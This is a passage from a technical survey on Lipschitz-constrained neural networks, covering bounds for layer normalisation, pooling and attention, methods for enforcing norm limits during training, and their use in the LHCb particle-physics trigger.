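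Layer normalisation, which transformers use, computes the mean and variance across the coordinates of a single input. It subtracts the mean, then divides the resulting vector $u$, which has $d$ entries, by $r = \sqrt{\|u\|_2^2/d + \varepsilon}$. *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) derives the Jacobian of the map from $u$ to $u/r$, which scales changes perpendicular to $u$ by $1/r$ and changes along $u$ by $\varepsilon/r^3$. Both factors are largest at $u = 0$, where they equal $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so layer normalisation is Lipschitz only because $\varepsilon > 0$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the Lipschitz constant is about 316 before any learned scale.

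Gouk and colleagues state that common pooling operations, which summarise windows of an image, are at worst 1-Lipschitz in every p-norm. This is true of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, if the windows do not overlap. But if one input value lies in $m$ windows, raising it can raise $m$ outputs, so the constant can reach $m^{1/p}$. With 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, some pixels lie in four windows, so the constant is 4 for $p = 1$ and 2 for $p = 2$. The constant stays at 1 despite overlap only for $p = \infty$.

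Average pooling over separate windows of $k$ values has $\ell_p$ operator norm $k^{-1/p}$, so for $p < \infty$ it shrinks distances more than the 1-Lipschitz limit requires. With 2 × 2 windows and the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$), the operator norm is 1/2, so a designer can multiply the pooling output by 2 and keep the network 1-Lipschitz.

### Attention

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ called tokens. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens:

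$$y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,W_V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors $W_Q x_i$. The scores $s_{ij}$ are products of two inputs, so doubling every token quadruples them.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm unless it is trivial. Two tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see why. Let $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = t$, let $W_V = 1$, and write the score as $a x_i x_j$ with $a > 0$. The first token's scores are both zero, so its output is the plain average, $t/2$. Moving $x_1$ slightly upwards shifts weight towards the distant token, and the output changes at the rate

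$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac12 + \frac{a t^2}{4}.$$

For $a = 1$ this is 25.5 at $t = 10$ and 2,500.5 at $t = 100$. Limiting the norms of the weight matrices makes $a$ smaller, but any positive $a$ leaves the rate unbounded. The paper also shows that adding biases to the queries and keys (the vectors $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$) does not make the rate bounded.

The paper's replacement, L2 attention, scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. It also requires $W_Q = W_K$ and multiplies the output by an extra matrix built from these weights. For $N$ tokens, the resulting Lipschitz bound grows like $\log N$ in the ∞-norm and $\sqrt{N}\log N$ in the 2-norm. At 1,000 tokens, the factor in the 2-norm bound that depends on sequence length is about 590, divided by the square root of the vector length $d$. Dividing the layer's output by the whole bound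 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but its output may then change very little when its input changes.

Restricting the inputs also restores a finite constant. If every token has Euclidean length at most $R$, *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of attention with respect to the query, the token whose output is being computed, by $R^2$ times the norms of the weight matrices. With $R = 1$ and norms of one, attention is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the query. The corresponding bound for the context, the tokens that the query attends to, is $2e^4 \approx 109$. Layer normalisation keeps the length of a token just below $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scale is applied, where $d$ is now the number of coordinates in a token, so $R^2$ can be as large as 768 for tokens with 768 coordinates.

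For tokens of bounded size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) bounds the local Lipschitz constant of self-attention by a multiple of $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the sequence length. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew only like $N^{1/4}$ on ordinary text, but like $\sqrt{N}$ on inputs constructed to be difficult. A Lipschitz guarantee has to cover the worst case, which measurements on ordinary text can underestimate. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) develops a local bound that depends on the attention weights.

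The downhill step that repairs skip connections works for part of attention too. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, update a query $x$ with context tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ by

$$x - \eta \sum_j P_j\,A y_j, \qquad P_j = \frac{e^{x^{\top}Ay_j}}{\sum_k e^{x^{\top}Ay_k}}, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le \frac{2}{\max_y \|Ay\|_2^2},$$

where the maximum runs over all permitted tokens. The sum is the gradient of the convex function $\log \sum_j e^{x^{\top}Ay_j}$, whose curvature is at most $\max_y \|Ay\|_2^2$. The step is therefore 1-Lipschitz in $x$ for a fixed context. As the context changes, Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists. In self-attention every token is also part of the context, so this does not make the map from the whole sequence to its output 1-Lipschitz. They mention another 2026 construction,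 based on an implicit version of the downhill step, that does give a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer.

Other designs change more of the transformer. LipsFormer, as Brau and colleagues describe it, replaces dot products with scaled cosine similarity, which does not grow with the size of the tokens. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that centres each token without dividing by its standard deviation, and puts small weights on the residual branches. LipNeXt drops attention. It applies an orthogonal matrix to the channels, shifts values to neighbouring positions and then applies the matrix's transpose. Each step preserves Euclidean length, so the combination is exactly 1-Lipschitz, and stacking layers spreads information across the image. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guarantees against perturbations as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand,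 and they consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stabilising training than for providing such guarantees.

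## Enforcing row-sum and column-sum limits during training

Any ordinary gradient step during training can push a row or column sum past its limit. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, one pass over the weights gives the exact norm, so it is practical to check it at every step. The designer still has to choose when to correct the weights and how to shrink them.

### Correcting after the step or inside the forward pass

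Gouk and colleagues let the optimiser take its usual step, then correct every matrix that breaks the limit:

```
for each batch of training examples:
    G = gradient of the loss with respect to the weights W
    W = optimiser_step(W, G)
    for each layer k:
        W[k] = correct(W[k])
```

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, instead store a free matrix $V_k$ for each layer, with no limit on its entries. The network computes with a corrected copy of it, and the gradient flows back through the correction:

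```
for each batch of training examples:
    for each layer k:
        W[k] = correct(V[k])
    compute the loss of the network with weights W
    G = gradient of the loss with respect to V, through correct
    V = optimiser_step(V, G)
after training, keep correct(V[k]) and discard V[k]
```

Correcting the weights after each optimiser step is simpler. The correction need not be differentiable, and the stored weights meet the limit whenever training stops. Gouk and colleagues used this method with two optimisers and reported that it increased training time by a few per cent. However, the optimiser computes each step without accounting for the limit, so the correction may undo part of the step.

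Normalising in the forward pass gives the optimiser a gradient that already accounts for the limit. Take one column $v$ of a free matrix, with absolute sum $s > 1$, and let the network use $w = v/s$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \frac{1}{s}\left(g_i - (g^{\top} w)\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\right).$$

The second term appears because enlarging one entry of $v$ shrinks all the others after the division. Multiplying each component of the gradient by the corresponding $v_i$ and summing gives zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to $v$. It can move weight between entries of the column, but it has no component that shrinks the whole column.

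Sending gradients through the correction can trap a column at the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a column has a single entry, $v = 2$, which the network uses as $w = 1$, and the loss is $(w - 0.5)^2$. Any small change in $v$ leaves $w$ at 1, so the gradient is zero and training never reaches 0.5. Correcting the weight after each gradient step avoids this, because the stored weight is then 1 and the next step lowers it. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that such toy examples exist, but note that the standard software for spectral normalisation also sends gradients through the correction. A small penalty on the size of $V$ would also free the column by slowly pulling $v$ below the limit.

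### Three ways to shrink a matrix

The example matrix has columns $(1, 3)$ and $(-2, 0)$, with absolute sums 4 and 2. To bring both sums down to at most one, we can divide the whole matrix by 4, divide each column by its own sum, or replace each column by the permitted column nearest to it in Euclidean distance. The results are, in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -1 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

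| Correction | Column sums | Sum of squared changes | 1-norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-matrix rescaling | 1 and 0.5 | 7.875 | 3 |
| Per-column rescaling | 1 and 1 | 6.625 | 3 |
| Euclidean projection | 1 and 1 | 6 | 3 |

Whole-matrix rescaling preserves the layer's function up to a constant factor, but the largest column determines how much all the others shrink. Here the second column ends up with half the sum it could have. In a layer with a thousand inputs, a single large column can leave the other 999 far below the limit. Per-column rescaling avoids this. Kitouni and colleagues found that it tends to train better than whole-matrix rescaling, although they give no figures for the difference.

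They also write that per-column rescaling would not work in convolutional networks. Rescaling each column of the full matrix separately could give a filter different weights at different positions. But all the columns for one input channel contain the same filter weights, so we can divide every filter's weights for that channel by the channel's largest column sum. This keeps the filters the same at every position and makes every column sum at most one.

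Gouk and colleagues describe whole-matrix rescaling as a projection to the closest permitted matrix, which is true if we measure distance by the operator norm of the difference. Let $\|W\| > 1$ and let $U$ be any matrix with $\|U\| \le 1$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|W - U\| \ge \|W\| - \|U\| \ge \|W\| - 1,$$

and $U = W/\|W\|$ reaches this bound. The proof works for every operator norm. But the closest matrix in this sense is usually not unique, as the last column of the table shows: all three corrections change the example by exactly $4 - 1 = 3$ in the 1-norm.

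The choice between rescaling and projection matters more when the correction is applied after each gradient step. Suppose one column $w$ should minimise the loss $-(w_1 + 3w_2)$. The best permitted column is $(0, 1)$, with loss $-3$. Each gradient step adds a multiple of $(1, 3)$ to the column. If rescaling follows every step, the column settles at $(0.25, 0.75)$, with loss $-2.5$, because further steps change only its length and rescaling reverses that change. With Euclidean projection, which the standard theory of projected gradient descent assumes, training reaches $(0, 1)$. Rescaling inside the forward pass also gets there, to within the step size, because the gradient formula above shows that moving weight from $w_1$ to $w_2$ lowers the loss.

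### The projection algorithm and its zeros

The Euclidean projection treats each column separately. If the column's absolute values sum to at most one, the column stays unchanged. Otherwise, weights with absolute value below $\tau$ become zero, and the absolute values of those that remain nonzero all shrink by $\tau$. The shrinkage is equal because the projection minimizes the sum of squared changes. If one remaining weight shrank more than another, shifting a little of the shrinkage from the first to the second would reduce that sum without changing the column's absolute sum.

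All that remains is to find the $\tau$ for which the new absolute values add up to one. Anil and colleagues use a method based on sorting, which they take from Condat:

1. Sort the absolute values in decreasing order, $u_1 \ge u_2 \ge \dots$
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $(u_1 + \dots + u_k - 1)/k < u_k$.
3. Set $\tau = (u_1 + \dots + u_k - 1)/k$.
4. Replace each weight $w_i$ by $\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\max(|w_i| - \tau, 0)$.

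For the column $(1, 3)$, the sorted values are 3 and 1. The test holds for $k = 1$, since $2 < 3$, but fails for $k = 2$, since $1.5 > 1$. So $\tau = 2$ and the new column is $(0, 1)$. For $(0.9, -0.5, 0.1)$, projection uses $\tau = 0.2$ and gives $(0.7, -0.3, 0)$, whereas rescaling would give about $(0.6, -0.33, 0.07)$. Here projection keeps more of the largest weight but sets the smallest to zero.

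Anil and colleagues' pseudocode omits the absolute values and signs, so it projects onto a different set, in which each column's weights are nonnegative and sum to exactly one. It would turn $(-2, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ instead of $(-1, 0)$, and enlarge the permitted column $(0.25, 0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Anyone copying it needs to add the sign handling and the initial check for whether a column is already within the limit.

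The number of zeros depends on how far the column lies outside the limit. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a common random initialisation draws weights uniformly from about $-0.055$ to $0.055$, so each column's absolute values sum to about 27. Projection then sets roughly four fifths of the weights to zero, while rescaling keeps every weight but divides it by about 27. Kitouni and colleagues list initialisation among the things to improve in networks of this kind.

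Later in training, a step overshoots the limit by only a small amount $\varepsilon$, and projection reduces the magnitude of each of the $k$ remaining nonzero weights by $\varepsilon/k$. Because this reduction is equal across weights, whereas rescaling shrinks the largest weights most, a weight soon reaches zero unless gradient steps keep increasing its magnitude. If projection is applied after each step, a zeroed weight still receives its ordinary gradient and can become nonzero at the next step. If projection is part of the forward pass, the weight receives no gradient, because a small change to an entry with magnitude below $\tau$ affects neither the entry's output nor $\tau$. It can become nonzero again only after changes to the larger entries have lowered $\tau$.

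### Limits on rows and on single weights

For $p = \infty$, the same three corrections apply to the rows, each of which holds the incoming weights of one unit. Both rows of the example have absolute sum 3, so dividing the whole matrix and dividing each row by its own sum give the same result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.33 & -0.67 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Projecting the rows $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 0)$ gives $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Projecting the columns instead gives the same matrix in this case. This matrix rotates the plane by a quarter turn, which preserves every p-norm.

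To impose both limits at once, we can rescale the rows and then the columns. The second pass only makes entries smaller, so it cannot push a row sum back above one. The example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.67 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which keeps more of the second column than dividing the whole matrix by 4.

A single-output network whose inputs we measure in the 1-norm has another option. Its first layer can go from the 1-norm to the ∞-norm, which requires only that no weight exceed one in absolute value, and its later layers then need row sums of at most one. For the first layer, the Euclidean projection just clips each weight to the range from $-1$ to $1$. The example becomes

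$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose first column has sum 2, twice what a column limit would allow.

Clipping each weight to $[-1, 1]$ is not enough for the later layers, because their inputs are measured in the ∞-norm, and a row of $n$ clipped weights can still have an absolute sum of $n$. The first Wasserstein GANs clipped every weight in the critic to a small range. Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues (2018) point out in *MaxGain* that this keeps the Lipschitz constant finite but does not set it to a known value.

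*MaxGain* replaces the operator norm with the largest stretch that a layer applies to any example in the current batch, and divides the matrix by that number if it exceeds the limit. The method works for every $p$, including those for which the norm is NP-hard to compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the limit, because the batch may not include an input in the direction that the layer stretches most. If the example matrix received only the inputs $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, both of which it stretches by 2 in the 1-norm, the correction would halve the matrix and leave its norm at 2.

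### The 2018 comparison of three norms

Gouk and colleagues compared limits for $p = 1$, 2 and ∞ in the same networks, rescaling each whole weight matrix after each step. They set the same limit $\lambda$ for every layer, so a network with $K$ layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^K$.

Their first test was a function of one variable, $\sin(x) + \tfrac15 \cos(19x)$, which adds a small, fast ripple to a slow wave. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 1,000 points between $-5$ and $5$. The slow wave's slope never exceeds 1, while the ripple's alone reaches 3.8, so a 1-Lipschitz network should be able to fit the wave without the ripple. With $\lambda = 1$, the networks failed to fit even the wave under any of the three norms. Looser limits let them fit the wave alone, and still looser ones let them fit the ripple too.

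Since the sine is 1-Lipschitz, Gouk and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the optimisation. They also found that the three norms gave different results at the same limit, even though all three agree on the input and output, which are single numbers. But the norms permit different matrices in the hidden layers, and Gouk and colleagues' estimate of the norm for $p = 2$ can be too low.

Kitouni and colleagues later trained networks with a total limit of 1 on noisy samples of a sine, and these networks followed the curve and ignored an outlier. The limit of 1 therefore cannot by itself explain the earlier failure. The two experiments do not identify the cause, because Kitouni and colleagues changed several things at once. They rescaled each column separately, did so in the forward pass, and used GroupSort, which does not lose slope as ReLU does.

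The larger tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. VGG19 is a plain convolutional network, and the wide residual network adds skip connections.

| Limit on each layer | VGG19 | VGG19 with batch normalisation | Wide residual network with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.39% | 90.45% | 95.33% |
| p = 1 | 88.94% | 92.05% | 95.71% |
| p = 2 | 88.98% | 93.25% | 95.64% |
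| p = ∞ | 88.33% | 92.79% | 95.40% |

The limits made little difference to VGG19's accuracy on their own, but added 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points when combined with batch normalisation. For that combination, Gouk and colleagues also limited the scale of the batch normalisation layers, using a running average of the variance. Gains in the wide residual network were below 0.4 points. The accuracies are single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so the small differences between norms are weak evidence that any one norm is better.

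The limit for $p = \infty$ with batch normalisation had the highest average accuracy on seven of ten data sets of numerical measurements. Its average rank among the methods was 2.6, compared with 5.9 for batch normalisation alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

None of these classifiers was 1-Lipschitz. For VGG19 with $p = 2$, a limit of 2 per layer was tight enough to lower the accuracy, and the network whose layer norms Gouk and colleagues plotted used a limit of 4. Over 19 layers, that limit would guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most $4^{19}$, or about $3 \times 10^{11}$, but some layers exceeded 4 because a single round of power iteration had underestimated their norms. On the numerical data, the researchers tried limits from 2 to 20 for $p = 2$ and ∞, and from 5 to 50 for $p = 1$. With three layers, the tightest of these limits guarantee constants of at most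 8 for $p = 2$ and ∞, and 125 for $p = 1$. The experiments show that moderate limits can improve accuracy on new data, but they provide little evidence of how accurate a 1-Lipschitz classifier can be.

### A monotonic filter for particle collisions

LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses column-sum limits in practice. Its detector records about 30 million proton collisions a second, far more than it can store. Software called the trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost permanently. The detector's calibration drifts and the simulated training data are imperfect, so small measurement errors should not change the decision much.

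Kitouni and colleagues designed their network to find particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, and their decay products have large transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). The network scores each possible decay point from four numbers: the summed transverse momentum of two particles, how clearly both their tracks miss the collision point, how well the tracks meet, and how far the decay point is from the collision.

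In simulated data, an unconstrained network learned to reject the decay points furthest from the collision, because most come from other sources, such as particles striking the detector material. Rejecting them also discards the longest-lived particles, which interest physicists most and could include kinds nobody has yet observed. No training set can contain examples of an unknown particle. The researchers therefore wanted a score that never falls when the displacement or momentum rises and the other inputs stay the same.

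They start with a network $g$ that has Lipschitz constant at most $\lambda$ in the 1-norm. For $p = 1$ the dual exponent is ∞, so this limits the largest absolute entry of the gradient, which means that each partial derivative separately has to lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The final score is

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i,$$

where $I$ is the set of inputs in which the score must not fall. For these inputs,

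$$0 \le \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + \lambda \le 2\lambda.$$

The added term can double the Lipschitz constant, so making $f$ 1-Lipschitz requires training $g$ with $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Rescaling the inputs before training is enough to let the score respond more strongly to one input than to another.

The construction makes $f$ monotonic for every $p$, although Kitouni and colleagues say that it works only with the 1-norm. A bound in any p-norm keeps each partial derivative of $g$ between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. But other norms exclude some monotonic functions that the 1-norm allows, as *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) shows with a picture. With two monotonic inputs and $p = 1$, the possible gradients of $g$ fill a square, which the added term shifts so that one corner lies at zero. With $p = 2$, they fill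 only the disc inside that square, which misses the corner. The two partial derivatives of $f$ then always add up to at least $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda \approx 0.59\lambda$, so the score cannot level off in both inputs at once.

Even with $p = 1$, the score is flat in a monotonic input only where $g$ has slope exactly $-\lambda$. The network therefore has to use all of the slope that the limit permits, which is why the researchers chose GroupSort over ReLU. They divide the limit equally among the $m$ layers and replace each column $v$ of a weight matrix by

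$$\frac{v}{\max\left(1,\; \lambda^{-1/m}\,\|v\|_1\right)}.$$

For a total limit of 2 and three layers, each column sum can reach $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. Nolte and colleagues print the same formula but write inputs as row vectors, so a layer computes $xW$ instead of $Wx$. Each column then holds the weights into one unit, so the formula enforces the limit for $p = \infty$. The score is still monotonic, but this stricter limit excludes functions that the 1-norm would allow. Anyone implementing the method should therefore check whether the software stores the weights into a unit as a row or a column.

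The LHCb network had three layers of width 20 and $\lambda = 2$. In simulation, it kept a nearly constant share of the particles that lived longer than a few picoseconds, but it lost a few per cent of the particles overall. Decision trees with a monotonicity constraint also kept the long-lived particles, but the share they accepted jumped at certain input values, which makes it harder to correct later measurements for the particles the trigger missed. The network also ran four times as fast as the trees LHCb had been using.

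LHCb adopted the network for its Run 3 data-taking period, and Nolte and colleagues report that it was selecting collisions in 2022. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two larger versions for the trigger's second stage, which has more time and more complete measurements. Each has four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units. The version that combines two particle tracks is monotonic in 4 of its 9 inputs, and the version that combines three is monotonic in 7 of its 17.

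Delaney and colleagues chose the Lipschitz limits based on the detector's resolution, so that a typical measurement error cannot change the score much. On a simulated type of decay that was not in the training data, the two-track network accepted more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, and about as many of the others. Its acceptance still dropped somewhat at the largest displacements. The monotonicity guarantee holds only if the other inputs stay fixed, and some of the non-monotonic inputs look more like background there.

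In the most recent report, *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (September 2026) describe two further networks, which recognise muons and electrons in the first stage of the trigger and have been running stably in production. Although inputs are measured in the 1-norm, both networks use the mixed arrangement, which limits each single weight in the first layer and the row sums in later layers. Each has about 500 parameters and takes less than 1% of the processing time. For each network, the researchers chose the smallest Lipschitz constant that did not reduce accuracy on validation data.

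The published results come from simulation. With the share of wrongly accepted particles held fixed, the muon network found up to 1.3 times as many muons as the earlier method. At low momentum, the electron network found 69% of electrons, compared with 12% for the earlier method.

To test how much of the robustness comes from the Lipschitz limit, Casais Vidal and colleagues also trained identical networks with limits too loose to matter. Under normal conditions the constrained and unconstrained networks performed identically, and small distortions of the detector barely affected either. They differed only under large distortions. When the simulation displaced two muon stations by 20 mm in opposite directions, far more than expected during operation, the constrained network found 83% of muons and the unconstrained one 75%. With electron showers 30% wider than normal, the figures were 81% and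 76%. A tighter limit would have helped more in these cases but reduced accuracy under normal conditions. The researchers think this trade-off may become worthwhile at the upgraded, High-Luminosity collider, where they expect the detector's response to degrade significantly during data taking.

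## Enforcing a spectral-norm limit during training

The spectral norm is harder to control than row and column sums because power iteration only approaches it from below. Methods for limiting it also differ in how they treat the smaller singular values, which determine the layer's slope in directions other than the steepest.

### Penalties on the largest singular value

In 2017 Yoshida and Miyato proposed adding a penalty to the training loss,

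$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \sigma_1(W_k)^2,$$

where $\sigma_1(W_k)$ is the largest singular value of layer $k$. To find the gradient for one matrix, let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the unit vectors for which $Wv_1 = \sigma_1 u_1$. A small change $\Delta W$ changes $\sigma_1$ by about $u_1^{\top} \Delta W\, v_1$, so the gradient of the penalty is $\lambda \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this matrix. It multiplies the largest singular value by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and leaves the others alone, whereas ordinary weight decay multiplies all of them by that factor.

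Adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_1^2$ to the loss does not guarantee any limit on the final norm. If the rest of the loss falls at a rate $c$ as $\sigma_1$ grows, training settles where the penalty rises at the same rate, which is at $\sigma_1 = c/\lambda$. For example, the norm is 10 when $c = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, but we don't know $c$ in advance.

Anil and colleagues tried a related penalty on the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian at the training examples, again estimated by power iteration. For ReLU networks on MNIST, the penalty lowered the test error from 1.61% to 1.05%, the lowest of the seven training schemes they compared. But it discourages steep slopes only near the training examples, so it can't support a guarantee for other inputs.

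### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues' spectral normalisation divides each matrix by an estimate of its norm in the forward pass. It stores one vector per layer and updates it with a single round of power iteration at every training step. The network then computes with $\bar W = W/\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the resulting estimate. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar W$ and the estimate is accurate, the gradient with respect to the stored matrix is

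$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\left(G - \langle G, \bar W\rangle\, u_1 v_1^{\top}\right),$$

where $\langle G, \bar W\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. As with a rescaled column, this gradient is perpendicular to the stored matrix. The original method divides even when the norm is below one, which enlarges small matrices. Gouk and colleagues' version divides only when the norm exceeds the limit.

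Because $\hat\sigma$ can be too low, the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above the limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that normalising with two rounds per step left the weight norms of its language models about 10% above the limit. Ten layers that each exceed a limit of 1 by 10% could together have a Lipschitz constant of 2.6 instead of 1. After training, it takes little compute to run many more rounds, or to compute an upper bound by Gram iteration, and divide each matrix again by the result.

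Dividing by the spectral norm also shrinks every singular value by the same factor. The example matrix multiplied by one half has singular values 1.63 and 0.92, and normalisation turns them into 1 and 0.57, although the second was already within the limit. If ten layers each did this along the same direction, they would shrink differences in that direction by a factor of about 300. Training could bring the smaller singular values back up to one, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

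### Setting every singular value to one

Orthonormal weights avoid this loss of slope because all their singular values equal one. A matrix with orthonormal columns preserves the length of every input, and one with orthonormal rows preserves the length of every backpropagated gradient, but only a square matrix can do both.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, move the weights towards this state after each gradient step:

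$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^{\top} W.$$

The extra term in the update comes from the gradient of a penalty on $\|W^{\top}W - I\|_F^2$, which is zero when the columns of $W$ are orthonormal. Substituting the singular value decomposition shows that the update keeps the singular vectors and changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1 - \sigma^2)$. This increases values below one and decreases values moderately above one.

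With $\beta = 0.0003$, a common choice, singular values change very slowly. A singular value of 0.5 reaches only about 0.506 after 50 updates, even if the gradient steps do not move it. Anil and colleagues point out that the weights may therefore be far from orthonormal when training stops, especially if it stops early.

Björck orthonormalisation, an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971, takes much larger steps. Its first-order version is the Parseval update with $\beta = \tfrac12$,

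$$A_{k+1} = \tfrac32 A_k - \tfrac12 A_k A_k^{\top} A_k,$$

and it converges to the orthonormal matrix closest to $A_0$ in Euclidean distance. Anil and colleagues run it inside the forward pass and send gradients through it, so the network always computes with nearly orthonormal weights.

A sufficient condition for convergence is $\|A_0^{\top}A_0 - I\|_2 < 1$, meaning every singular value lies strictly between 0 and $\sqrt2$. (For a matrix with more columns than rows, $A_0A_0^{\top}$ replaces $A_0^{\top}A_0$.) The example matrix fails this condition, and its larger singular value, 3.26, would jump to −12.4 in one step and then diverge. Dividing the matrix by any upper bound on its spectral norm prevents this. Anil and colleagues suggest bounds such as $\sqrt m\,\|W\|_\infty$ for $m$ rows, but $\sqrt{\|W\|_1\|W\|_\infty}$ is never looser and takes about as little computation.

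For the example matrix, that bound is $\sqrt{12}$, and division leaves singular values of 0.940 and 0.532. The smaller one then goes through 0.723, 0.895 and 0.984 to 0.9996 after four iterations. The limit is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{26}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & -0.98 \\ 0.98 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 79 degrees.

Very small singular values converge more slowly because each iteration multiplies them by only about 1.5. Anil and colleagues found that around 15 iterations usually give a close approximation. That many iterations take too much computation for wide layers, so they used two or three during training and 15 or more at the end. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, three iterations took 0.059 seconds and ten took 0.21 seconds. Applying the steps directly to the layer's input vector, without forming the orthonormal matrix, cut the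 time for three iterations to about a millisecond. But the number of multiplications triples with each extra iteration, so ten iterations took 2.88 seconds this way.

Stopping the iteration early does not break the Lipschitz guarantee. For $\sigma \ge 0$, the function $\tfrac32\sigma - \tfrac12\sigma^3$ reaches its maximum value of one at $\sigma = 1$, so singular values that start between 0 and 1 approach one from below. With too few iterations, the layer shrinks its inputs more than intended, whereas too few rounds of power iteration can leave its spectral norm above the limit.

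The Cayley transform produces exactly orthonormal square matrices, apart from rounding. From a free matrix $V$ it forms $A = V - V^{\top}$ and then

$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

The Cayley transform $Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ of a skew-symmetric matrix $A$ is orthogonal. Because $A^{\top} = -A$ and the factors commute, $Q^{\top}Q = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1} = I$. In two dimensions, $A$ has one free number $a$, and $Q$ is a rotation by an angle of $2\arctan a$, so the transform reaches every rotation except the half turn. It can't produce reflections in any dimension, but multiplying $Q$ by a fixed diagonal matrix of signs adds some. Trockman and Kolter applied the transform to circular convolutions in 2021, working in the Fourier domain, where each frequency has its own small matrix to invert.

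Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers, from 2022, need neither an inverse nor an iteration. They divide column $i$ of a free matrix $P$ by the square root of $s_i = \sum_j |(P^{\top}P)_{ij}|$. To see that the result has a spectral norm of at most one, let $z_i = x_i/\sqrt{s_i}$. Since $2|z_i z_j| \le z_i^2 + z_j^2$,

$$\|Pz\|_2^2 \le \sum_{i,j} |(P^{\top}P)_{ij}|\,\frac{z_i^2 + z_j^2}{2} = \sum_i s_i z_i^2 = \|x\|_2^2.$$

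If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular, $s_i$ is the squared length of column $i$ and the result is exactly orthonormal. For the example matrix, $s = (12, 6)$, and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.71, compared with 1 and 0.57 after spectral normalisation. The bound is looser for large matrices whose columns overlap. A 1,000 × 1,000 random Gaussian matrix has a spectral norm of about 0.39 after rescaling, so the layer gets close to the maximum allowed slope of 1 only if training makes the columns nearly perpendicular.

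### When orthonormal weights are enough

Requiring every singular value to equal one excludes many matrices that a spectral-norm limit allows, but it may not exclude many functions. Anil and colleagues state a theorem about single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most one and whose gradient has length one almost everywhere, as the gradient of an ideal Wasserstein critic does. In such a network, according to the theorem, each weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal one, without changing the function the network computes.

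The backpropagated gradient has norm one at both the output and the input. Since no layer can increase this norm, every layer must preserve it. At each matrix $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the gradient must therefore have no component along any column of $U$ whose singular value is below one. Changes in those directions do not affect the output, so raising their singular values to one should not affect it either.

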